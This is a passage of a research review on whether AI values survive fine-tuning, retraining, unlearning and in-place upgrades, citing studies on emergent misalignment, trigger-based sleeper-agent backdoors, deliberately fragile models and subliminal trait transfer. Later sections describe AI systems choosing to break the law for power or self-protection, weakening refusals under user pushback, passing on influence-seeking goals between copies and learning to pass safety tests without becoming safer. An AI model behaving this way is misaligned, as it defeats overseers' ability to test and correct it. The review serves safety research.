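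| Keeping internal signals steady on the new data (LwF) | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Merging weights after training (MagMax) | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |

After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, the model gave unsafe answers to two thirds of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the same number of film reviews did far less damage, possibly in part because a model that has learned to reply "positive" or "negative" rarely writes answers long enough to be harmful.

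DER, Refresh and A-GEM removed nearly all of the loss of safety using only 250 or 500 stored safety examples, equal to 5% of the new data. LwF did almost as well without stored examples, but it failed when a fifth of the new data was harmful. Elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to the weights that matter most for the old task, left the model unsafe after training on mathematics and cut its programming score by more than half.

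Alssum and colleagues also tested DER on two other model families, again training on mathematics. It reduced the attack success rate from 83.7% to 7.1% in Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% in Gemma-2B. The researchers do not say whether the training data in that test were entirely harmless.

The damage can also appear over a series of updates. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. Over the four stages, the attack success rate averaged 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, up from 2.1% at the start, and 44.2% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, up from 3.2%. For Qwen3-4B it averaged 16.6%. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes weight changes, halved the rate in Qwen2.5 but lowered it only to 40.2% in LLaMA-3.1, so such penalties look unreliable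 for protecting refusals.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Harmful training data on one narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on many others. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment* in 2025. For example, a model trained only to give bad advice in one field might start giving malicious answers to innocent questions about something else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a loss of refusals, in which the model only becomes more willing to help with harmful requests.

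Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families and sizes, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Different scoring methods may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, earlier work found that measured misalignment changed substantially when researchers used different judges or cut-offs on the same answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier studies had reported that a little further training could quickly restore good behaviour, but most of that recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

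Emergent misalignment may also be easy to avoid when a developer is watching for it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping training early prevented broad misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance.

Narrow training may mainly strengthen a character that the model could already play. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this by finding a small set of directions in a model's internal signals that correspond to such a character. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model made it misaligned without any fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) successfully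 used a model's internal signals before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. If this explanation is right, a fine-tuned model can behave well and still contain other characters that later training can bring out.

### Dispositions that outlast later training

Unwanted dispositions can be hard to remove. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. A likely reason is that training mostly corrects what a model does on the training examples, where the hidden behaviour seldom appears. Ordinary traits can also persist. In a follow-up to its work on Gemini, Google DeepMind's team reports that removing examples of an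 unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often fails to remove the trait.

To test whether a disposition learned in pretraining lasts, Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved well, or badly, in high-stakes situations. Others got fewer of these documents, in an extra billion tokens at the end. Every model then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. In the tests after post-training, the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

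| Pretraining data about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI, at the end | 1% | 9% |
| Badly behaved AI, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI, at the end | 74% | 43% |

In experiments by Tice and colleagues, a good disposition lasted through post-training. Models trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action about a quarter as often as the ordinary model, even after identical post-training. The effect also appeared on questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

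The results for bad behaviour do not support a simple rule that whatever a model learns first lasts longest. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. When such documents came at the end, much of the bad disposition survived.

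There are two other reasons for caution: cost limited the researchers to a single run for each mixture, and their post-training did little to target these dispositions directly. Its safety examples mostly dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power.

### Do models revert towards their pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, a property they call *elasticity*. They compare a model to springs joined end to end, one for each dataset it has learned from:

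F ∝ |D| × ΔKL

F is the force, which is the same on every spring. |D| is the size of a dataset, which acts as the spring's stiffness, and ΔKL is how far the model's outputs move away from that dataset. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and safety training used 100 million, the same disturbance would move the model's outputs 10,000 times as far from the safety data as from the pretraining data.

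The derivation treats the model as fitted to the old and new datasets together, but developers usually fine-tune on the new data alone. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation.

In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples began with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the models returning close to their pretrained behaviour. In further tests, the initial fall was faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining. However, the new data directly taught the opposite behaviour, so it is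 hard to tell whether the decline came from a tendency to revert to pretrained behaviour or from the new examples themselves.

Tice and colleagues tested whether further training on harmless data would cause reversion by training their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates of misaligned choices stayed close to where post-training had left them. The ordinary model was a weak test because post-training had changed its rate only moderately. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining was a stronger test because post-training had roughly halved its rate, and that rate did not return to its old level.

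Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict:

- **The new data.** Ji and colleagues used examples that opposed the earlier training. Tice and colleagues took theirs from collections that the models had already trained on, which may have worked as a kind of replay.
- **The amount of post-training.** Ji and colleagues used at most 10,000 examples to instil the good behaviour, while Tice and colleagues used over two million conversations. By the spring formula, a larger dataset should hold the model more firmly.
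- **The measure.** Ji and colleagues scored text that the models wrote, whereas Tice and colleagues offered two ready-made options. A model could keep choosing the better option while becoming readier to write something harmful.

Model size is a less likely explanation, because both studies used models of about 7 billion parameters.

Bach and colleagues provide some evidence of reversion on harmless data. They fine-tuned models on different parts of a general instruction dataset and measured each resulting model's KL divergence from the pretrained and safety-trained versions. Qwen2.5-7B ended up closer to the pretrained version after training on examples with unusually large gradients than after training on examples with medium gradients (0.14 against 0.18), and further from the safety-trained version (0.25 against 0.17). LLaMA-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. But a model that loses recently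 learned behavior will often become more similar to its earlier version, even without a specific tendency to revert. Reversion therefore fairly describes some losses of safety, but the evidence does not establish that it happens in general.

### What makes a disposition last

Whether a disposition survives further training depends partly on when the model learned it. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues proposed that developers build human preferences into pretraining instead of adding them only afterwards. Li and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after each short passage of its pretraining text, and continued the practice in post-training. A comparison model learned to give verdicts only in post-training.

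Both models stayed safe after harmless fine-tuning. When the new data were harmful, the habit learned only in post-training soon disappeared, while the one learned in both stages held up much better. But this protection depended on Li and colleagues mixing about 30 old examples into the new data and prompting the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without these measures, the model with the earlier training had an attack success rate of 20.75% instead of 0% after harmless fine-tuning, and 79.5% instead of 7% after harmful fine-tuning.

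Broader training also seems to help. The model that had seen verdicts throughout pretraining recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for the other model. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider range of contexts. Tice and colleagues' documents, by contrast, focused on AI systems in high-stakes situations. They had little effect on general personality traits and did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

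How closely the new data resembles the old also affects what survives. Hsiung and colleagues trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on different sets of 5,000 safety examples, chosen by how closely they resembled the later fine-tuning data. All the versions initially gave harmful answers about 7% of the time. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate was 44.7% for the version with the most similar safety examples and 39.7% for the one with the least similar. The difference between the two was therefore 5 percentage points, which is small compared with the rise of more than 30 points that fine-tuning caused in both.

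Bach and colleagues found that the individual examples with the largest gradients did the most harm. Many of these called for very short answers where the safety-trained model would have given long ones. Training only on examples with medium gradients reduced the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 10.2% in Qwen2.5 and from 44.2% to 18.3% in LLaMA-3.1. The film-review result suggests that short answers are not always harmful, so how far an example departs from the model's existing behavior may matter more than its format.

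Rehearsal has the most consistent support. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, added different numbers of safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples and scored the harmfulness of the resulting model from 0 to 4. The score was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones and 0.95 with 250. It then fell more slowly, to 0.57 with 1,000. With 150 refusals spread evenly over different kinds of harm, the score was 1.19, so variety made a small sample more useful. Pham and colleagues describe their starting model only as LLaMA 2 7B, which leaves unclear whether it had already had safety training, so some of the benefit may have come from teaching new behaviour instead of preserving old behaviour.

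Alssum and colleagues tested rehearsal more clearly by starting from a model that they had already trained to refuse. Even when a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, DER with 50 stored examples kept the attack success rate at 3.5%, compared with 76.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. The share of old data was about 1%, the same share that prevented most forgetting in Bethune and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

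However, a developer can rehearse only the behaviour that the stored examples contain. Examples of refusing dangerous requests may not help preserve a different disposition, such as asking before deleting a user's files, and none of these experiments tested whether they would.

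## What passes from an old model to one trained afresh?

An old model's dispositions can pass to a network trained from scratch only indirectly. The developer may reuse the training recipe, train the new network on text or grades that the old model produced, or deliberately aim for the same behaviour. Reusing the recipe does not guarantee the same behaviour, because two networks with the same data, design and settings can get the same test score and still behave differently in situations the test does not cover.

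### Many networks fit the same data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) traces this problem to *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on unseen data of the same kind as the training data. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed, which sets a run's random choices, then determine which network the developer gets.

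A model with two weights shows how starting weights can affect what a trained model does on new inputs. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in all the training data the two inputs are equal. If the correct output is 2 when both inputs are 1, any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. Both weights always get the same gradient, so training never changes the difference between them. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 1.2 and 0.8, and swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. The two resulting models give the same output whenever the inputs are equal, but when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the first outputs 1.2 and the second 0.8.

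D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in real networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Pairs of copies also disagreed on 51% of photographs of household objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of that disagreement arises only because the unusual photographs are harder, and networks that are usually wrong have more ways to differ. The spread in accuracy on pixelated images is better evidence, because it shows that some copies were consistently better than others.

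### How much language models vary between seeds

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two of the largest models, whose loss had spiked during training. The individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

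kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between seeds, measured by kappa, settled at about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. If chance agreement is 25%, as with even guesses among four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Gender bias scores also varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias.

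Larger models trained from different random seeds may agree more with each other. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between the predictions of models trained from five seeds in the same collection. The models became more alike early in training, when they had learned little beyond word frequencies. They moved apart as they began to use context, then slowly came together again. Larger models came together faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed most on common words and on grammatical ones such as "the". On rare words, trained models differed more than untrained ones did. If the same holds for behaviour, models trained with the same recipe will act more alike in common situations than in rare ones.

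### Starting weights, data order and later stages

The PolyPythias runs varied the starting weights and the data order together. The collection also includes models meant to isolate the effect of the starting weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that these models did not have different starting weights. Studies that relied on them to separate the effect of starting weights from that of data order are therefore unreliable on that point.

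Later training stages add their own variation. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, from five random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On a task of working out whom a pronoun referred to, accuracy always fell between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the models' reliance on gender stereotypes varied with both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed.

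Larger models have had fewer such tests, partly because repeating fine-tuning with several seeds is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), three post-training runs of a model with 27 billion parameters raised the rate of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points, but only the first increase was clearly distinguishable from zero. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier work in which the seed of harmless fine-tuning also affected a model's overall harmfulness.

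Reinforcement learning may allow more variation than supervised training. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, using five seeds for each method. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training did not require the written reasoning to stay in ordinary language. To measure how far it had drifted, they cut each solution off at ten points and had other models predict the answer from the fragment alone.

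After reinforcement learning, the reasoning of each Llama or Gemma run was harder for the other four runs of the same model to follow than it was after supervised training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run had drifted in its own direction. Qwen's reasoning was easier for its other runs to follow after reinforcement learning, probably because Qwen could already solve many of the problems. Before training, its first answer was right 41% of the time, compared with 6% for Llama and 2% for Gemma, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to find new ways of solving the problems, and developed new ways of writing along with them.

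The evidence that the runs developed in separate directions is indirect. Three ordinary chat models were also worse at following the Llama and Gemma reasoning after reinforcement learning, so the runs may have had trouble following each other's reasoning partly because all of it had become less clear. The experiment covered only one dataset and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Still, all five runs of each model started from the same pretrained weights, so any differences must have arisen in the last stage of training.

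### How an old model can teach a new one

Old models often help to train their successors. They write training text, choose which documents to keep, grade answers and serve as teachers in distillation, much as old game-playing agents have taught new ones. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, a 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a common practice in which companies run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the correct solutions, and train later models on them. Successors may also learn from what people write online about models such as Claude or ChatGPT.

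An old model can pass on a preference even if it writes nothing. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, study a method that only selects from existing pairs of better and worse answers. It scores each pair by how much an instruction such as "You love owls" increases the old model's preference for the better answer:

score = (ln p_better − ln p_worse) with the instruction − (ln p_better − ln p_worse) without it

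If the difference is 1.4 with the instruction and 1.0 without it, the pair's score is 0.4. A new model trained on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the preference, although neither model wrote any of the text for this purpose. An old model that grades a successor's answers could have a similar influence.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that traits can also pass through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. For example, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student had never seen the instruction about owls, but it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

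Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose a model's output on number lists is a + b and its output on a question about owls is b, with both weights starting at zero. Giving the teacher a liking for owls raises b to 1, which also changes its output on numbers from 0 to 1. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to match the teacher on numbers ends with a = b = 0.5. It has picked up half of the teacher's liking for owls without any training on owls. If the answer about owls depended on a separate weight c instead, the same training would not change it.

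*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes, more specifically, that the student learns a direction in its internal signals that does roughly what the teacher's instruction did. The researchers could not make a model favour some animals, including raccoons and frogs, by adding such a direction, and preferences for those animals did not transfer through numbers either. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes developed a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

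Later researchers disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of only LoRA's additions. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without one. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

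Feng and colleagues showed that a teacher's hidden preferences can pass to a student with or without LoRA. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student named the cat 87% of the time if it was trained with the smallest LoRA additions and 3% of the time if all its weights were trained. But penalties on weight changes also strengthened the transfer, and with far more data it occurred even when all the weights were trained. Limiting weight changes to protect old abilities could therefore make a student more likely to pick up a teacher's hidden preferences.

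The most important question for a successor with new random weights is whether the effect needs shared starting weights. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models whose training history was known. The table shows the percentage of students that preferred the teacher's animal more than every control model did, then the median increase in probability among those students, in percentage points.

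| What teacher and student shared | Pythia, 160 million parameters | OLMo, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% / 35.3 | 86% / 9.6 |
| Starting weights, but not data | 47% / 6.0 | 37% / 2.1 |
| Data, but not starting weights | 16% / 1.9 | 48% / 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% / 0.8 | 37% / 2.5 |

The Pythia models all trained on the same text, so their data could differ only in order. Shared starting weights clearly strengthened the effect in Pythia, but the effect did not require them in either family. The largest effects between different Pythia models often appeared only after the student had trained long enough to damage its general language ability.

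Distillation passed preferences on more reliably. When students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Much of the transfer happened simply because the teacher gave tokens related to bears slightly higher probabilities. In tests on small models, removing animal names from the comparison sharply reduced the transfer.

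All these students were already pretrained, unlike a new network. Tang and colleagues found that students with 2,000 steps of pretraining picked up almost none of the preference from a fully trained teacher, while students with 4,000 steps, or about 8 billion tokens, could acquire it. Machine-written text might therefore pass on few hidden preferences at the very start of pretraining and more later. The experiments mostly concern favourite animals, and they do not show whether something as complex as honesty passes on the same way.

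### Leaving something out

The main advantage of a new run is that the developer can exclude unwanted material from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared this with suppressing knowledge afterwards. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, first removing documents related to biological threats from the data for some of them. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from the final stage, many of them probably harmless. The models trained on filtered data showed no measurable loss of general ability.

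Before any further training, filtering and later suppression worked about equally well, but fine-tuning even on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the suppression, while it had no effect on the filtered models. The filtered models also held up well through 10,000 steps of training on up to 300 million tokens about the missing subject. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

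Filtering doesn't stop a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt, and later suppression worked better in this test. *DETER* (2026) found that actively suppressing a subject during pretraining, in addition to filtering, made it substantially harder to teach the model that subject later. Filtering also can't cover restrictions that arise after pretraining. *Pristine Models* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that developers still need ways to remove concepts later in such cases, but found that removal tends to damage useful knowledge.

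The results are less encouraging for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. They suggest that scientific knowledge depends on precise facts in a few documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text. Pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues fit this suggestion, since removing most discussion of AI improved the models' choices only modestly after post-training. A developer can therefore expect filtering to keep a body of facts out of a new model more reliably than a bad habit.

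### Retraining as the standard for unlearning

*Machine unlearning* is meant to remove the effect of some training data without starting again. Researchers judge it against a network retrained from scratch on the remaining data, because the deleted examples cannot have influenced that network. Checking that the edited model gets the deleted examples wrong would be a poor substitute, because a network that was never trained on a particular photograph of a cat may still classify it correctly after training on other photographs of cats.

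Retraining does not produce one definite network, however, since each seed gives a different one. The formal definition that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, discuss therefore compares probabilities. For any set R of possible networks, it requires

P(retrained network is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(edited network is in R) + δ

and the same with the two networks swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ make the standard stricter. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is zero, and 20% of retrained networks would answer a certain question correctly. The share of edited networks that answer it correctly must then be between 18.1% and 22.1%.

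Triantafillou and colleagues call this goal *untraining*, because it removes only the effect of particular examples, and reserve *unlearning* for the harder task of removing a dangerous subject or a type of behaviour. Untraining suits a person who wants their own records deleted. For unlearning, the right comparison is a network trained without any examples of that subject or behaviour, including those the developer has not identified. Retraining from scratch does not solve this problem, because the developer still has to find all the examples.

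The order of training makes even the narrower goal hard to reach. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning method to one dataset. The loss of accuracy in mathematics varied by more than 20% between orders, and models generally forgot the dataset most slowly if they had learned it last.

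The simplest unlearning method reverses gradient descent, raising the loss on the data to be forgotten with each step. Yu and colleagues prove that in linear models this magnifies differences between networks. If each step increases a difference by a tenth, ten steps multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Two networks with different training histories therefore move apart, and eventually they cannot both match the network retrained without that data. The proof covers only methods that use the data to be forgotten and nothing else.

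### What companies carry over

People can also carry behaviour from one model to the next. AI companies publish specifications of how their models should behave, and Forethought argues that these will influence much more capable successors, even though the companies present them as provisional. Changing a specification means getting many teams to agree again. It may also mean rebuilding a training pipeline designed around the old one, and it gives up behaviour tested in billions of conversations. Customers get used to how a model behaves and write software that depends on it. A company that abandons political impartiality risks protests if the public has come to expect it.

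None of this requires shared weights, so training from scratch does not free a developer from old choices. Forethought worries that rules written for today's models may suit later ones badly. It recommends preparing alternative specifications, training data and tests before a company needs to change course quickly.

The seed evidence supports part of this argument. A company that keeps its specification can test each new model against it, and train further or start again until a model passes. Behaviour that the tests cover should carry over well, but two models that both pass may differ in behaviour the tests don't cover.

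Forethought expects broad attitudes and goals to be the hardest things to change quickly between generations, because old models pass them on through training data. The seed studies suggest that such attitudes may instead vary by chance, because the training recipe does not determine them. Both could be true, since a trait can be hard to change on purpose and still differ between runs. The existing evidence is not enough to tell, because the studies that varied pretraining seeds used small models and mostly measured accuracy, word predictions and stereotypes. A direct test would train the same large model several times, from random weights through post-training, and then give each resulting model the same choices.

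## Can an advanced AI system be upgraded in place and keep its values?

An advanced AI system could probably keep most of its values through a modest number of upgrades in place, if its developers kept training it on those values and compared every version with a fixed reference. Experiments have not shown that this would work over a long series of upgrades, or in systems far more capable than today's. Tests that catch a bad update can also catch a bad new system, which reduces the advantage of upgrading in place over retraining.

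The argument for upgrading in place runs as follows:

1. The current system's values are good.
2. A small change leaves them nearly intact.
3. Developers can compare each version with the previous one and reverse any change that does damage.
4. A chain of small changes is therefore safer than a new system.

### Are the current values good?

Developers know how a system behaves in the situations they have tested and those it has encountered in use. An upgrade that adds abilities also puts the system in new situations. For example, an assistant that drafts payments for a person to approve has never had the chance to misuse a bank account. If an upgrade lets it move money itself, its values could prove unsuitable even if they haven't changed.

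A reader made a similar point in reply to Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal's *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, an essay on how values might change over many updates. The reader doubted that developers only need to preserve the decent behaviour of current language models as models become more capable.

Even an upgrade method that preserved values perfectly would leave them no more likely to be good than they were at the start. If there is an 80% chance that the starting values are good and a 90% chance that they survive the upgrades, the chance of ending with good values is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The starting values matter less if the system lets people correct it, because developers can then repair faults they find later. But the upgrades would also have to preserve the system's willingness to be corrected.

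### Does a small change leave values nearly intact?

A change to a model can be measured by the number of training examples, how far the weights move or how much the outputs change, and a change that is small by one measure can be large by another. Training on a few thousand mathematics problems removed most of a model's refusals, while some dispositions from pretraining lasted through millions of post-training examples.

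Clymer and colleagues tested a disposition closer to what people worry about in advanced systems. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on ordinary instructions, then gave it dilemmas in which it could break the law to gain power or protect itself. Its choices changed little. GPT-4o-mini's choices changed more, but its rate of bad choices first rose and then fell, which does not look like steady drift. Clymer and colleagues could not explain the difference and called the results inconclusive.

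A more basic difficulty is that a network's present behaviour does not determine how it will respond to training. For example, suppose a network has two weights and its output is w₂ × w₁ × x. If both weights are 1 in one version, and w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1 in another, the two versions always give the same output. Each is then trained for one step on an example where x is 1 and the correct output is 0.9, so both start with an error of 0.1. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. In the first version, each weight falls by 0.01 and the output for this example falls from 1 to about 0.98. In the second, the gradient for w₂ is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so w₂ falls by 0.1 to zero, and the output becomes zero for every input.

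*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of rearrangement in a general proof. For almost any forbidden answer and any update data, there is a network that behaves perfectly now but gives the forbidden answer after one training step. Another network with identical outputs before the update would stay safe after it, so no amount of questioning beforehand can tell the two apart.

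They also built language models with this weakness. Their training rewarded a model for giving good answers with its current weights and bad answers after a simulated update. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to a set of harmful requests before and after one real update on 32 harmless examples.

| Model | Before | After general instructions | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.5 |
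| Llama-3.2-3B, deliberately fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 92.3 |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 85.2 | 80.9 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B, deliberately fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 85.3 |

The ordinary models stayed fairly stable, and Bakman and colleagues do not claim that normal training produces such extreme fragility. Their result shows that stability is not guaranteed, but it provides little evidence about how often the problem occurs. The result matters for exact growth because an enlarged network that matches the old one on every input may still respond differently to the next round of training.

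### Can developers check each version?

Testing a version after an update will catch many kinds of damage, but developers have to train it further to learn how it will respond to the next update. They could copy the system, give each copy a short round of typical training, test the copies and discard them. The Vietnamese test of plasticity worked similarly. The trial updates would need to be varied, since the fragile models that failed after training on general instructions looked almost normal after training on mathematics.

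Testing whether an upgraded system has kept its values assumes that the system stays unchanged long enough to test. Developers now usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it, so customers use the same model that passed. Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single static base model and do not suit systems that keep changing.

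The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with a coding assistant that learns from whatever satisfies its users. Many users who argue with a refusal have a legitimate reason for their request, so the assistant learns to give way when people push back. After six months its refusals are weaker, although nobody attacked it, and the tests run before its release no longer describe how it behaves.

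The Initiative suggests requiring new tests once a system changes beyond a set limit from its tested state, logging what the system learns, and separating the part that learns from a stable part that carries safety behaviour. It does not describe any of these ideas as fully developed. A system that is tested continuously may also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

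### How values could change during use

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways a system's values could change once it learns on the job. The most direct is through the work itself. Developers can choose post-training tasks carefully, but a customer's tasks reward whatever the customer wants. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about their time.

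The system might also reorganise its values by reflecting on them. Richard Ngo uses the term *value systematisation* for coming to treat many separate values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. A person who cares about kindness, fairness and keeping promises might decide that these matter only because they increase welfare, and then start breaking promises when that seems to increase welfare. An AI system could have reasons to reflect in this way, for example when being helpful conflicts with being honest. Some of the resulting changes might be improvements, but developers could not easily predict them.

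Values could also spread between copies of a system that share a memory or weight updates. A copy with the goal of gaining influence over the future would have a reason to pass that goal on, so such goals might spread more readily than harmless ones.

Safety training is currently the last, or nearly the last, training a system gets before release. A system that keeps learning on the job could have months of further training after that, chosen to make it more useful at work. Tests before release would then be less informative, partly because developers would struggle to imitate the memories a system builds up over months. Keeping dangerous subjects out of pretraining would also give less protection, because the system could learn them later.

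According to the essay, these risks are much greater when people cannot read the updates and when updates are unbounded, so that the system can move arbitrarily far from the tested version. A system that learns by writing notes in ordinary language is easier to inspect and reset than one that changes its weights, although the notes are also easier to copy. Continual learning could also improve safety, since developers could monitor readable memories in addition to what they already monitor, and could correct a fault soon after it appeared.

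### The arithmetic of accumulation

If each update keeps the system's values with probability p, independently of the others, and lost values never return, the chance that the values survive n updates is pⁿ. If tests catch some failures and the developer reverses those updates, only the missed failures change the system's values. With p = 0.99 and tests that catch 90% of failures, the chance of a missed failure is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per update.

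| Chance that an update keeps the values | Failures caught and reversed | Chance that values survive 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | None | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 50% | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | None | 0.90 |

A method that sounds very reliable for one update can therefore be unreliable over a hundred. Without tests, a single redesign is the better choice when its probability of success, q, is above 0.37.

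Tests help a redesign as well, because a developer can discard a bad system and train another. If the tests pass every good system and catch a share d of bad ones, and each attempt is independent, the chance that the system finally accepted is good is

q / (q + (1 − q) × (1 − d))

With q = 0.5 and d = 0.9, this is 0.5/0.55, or 0.91. A redesign that works only half the time does about as well as 100 updates that each work 99% of the time, if the tests are equally good. But tests may work better on updates, because an updated system resembles its predecessor in most respects and an unexpected difference is easier to notice. A new system may differ in thousands of ways that do not matter. The risk also grows with repeated redesigns. The chance that five in a row are all good is 0.91⁵, or about 0.62.

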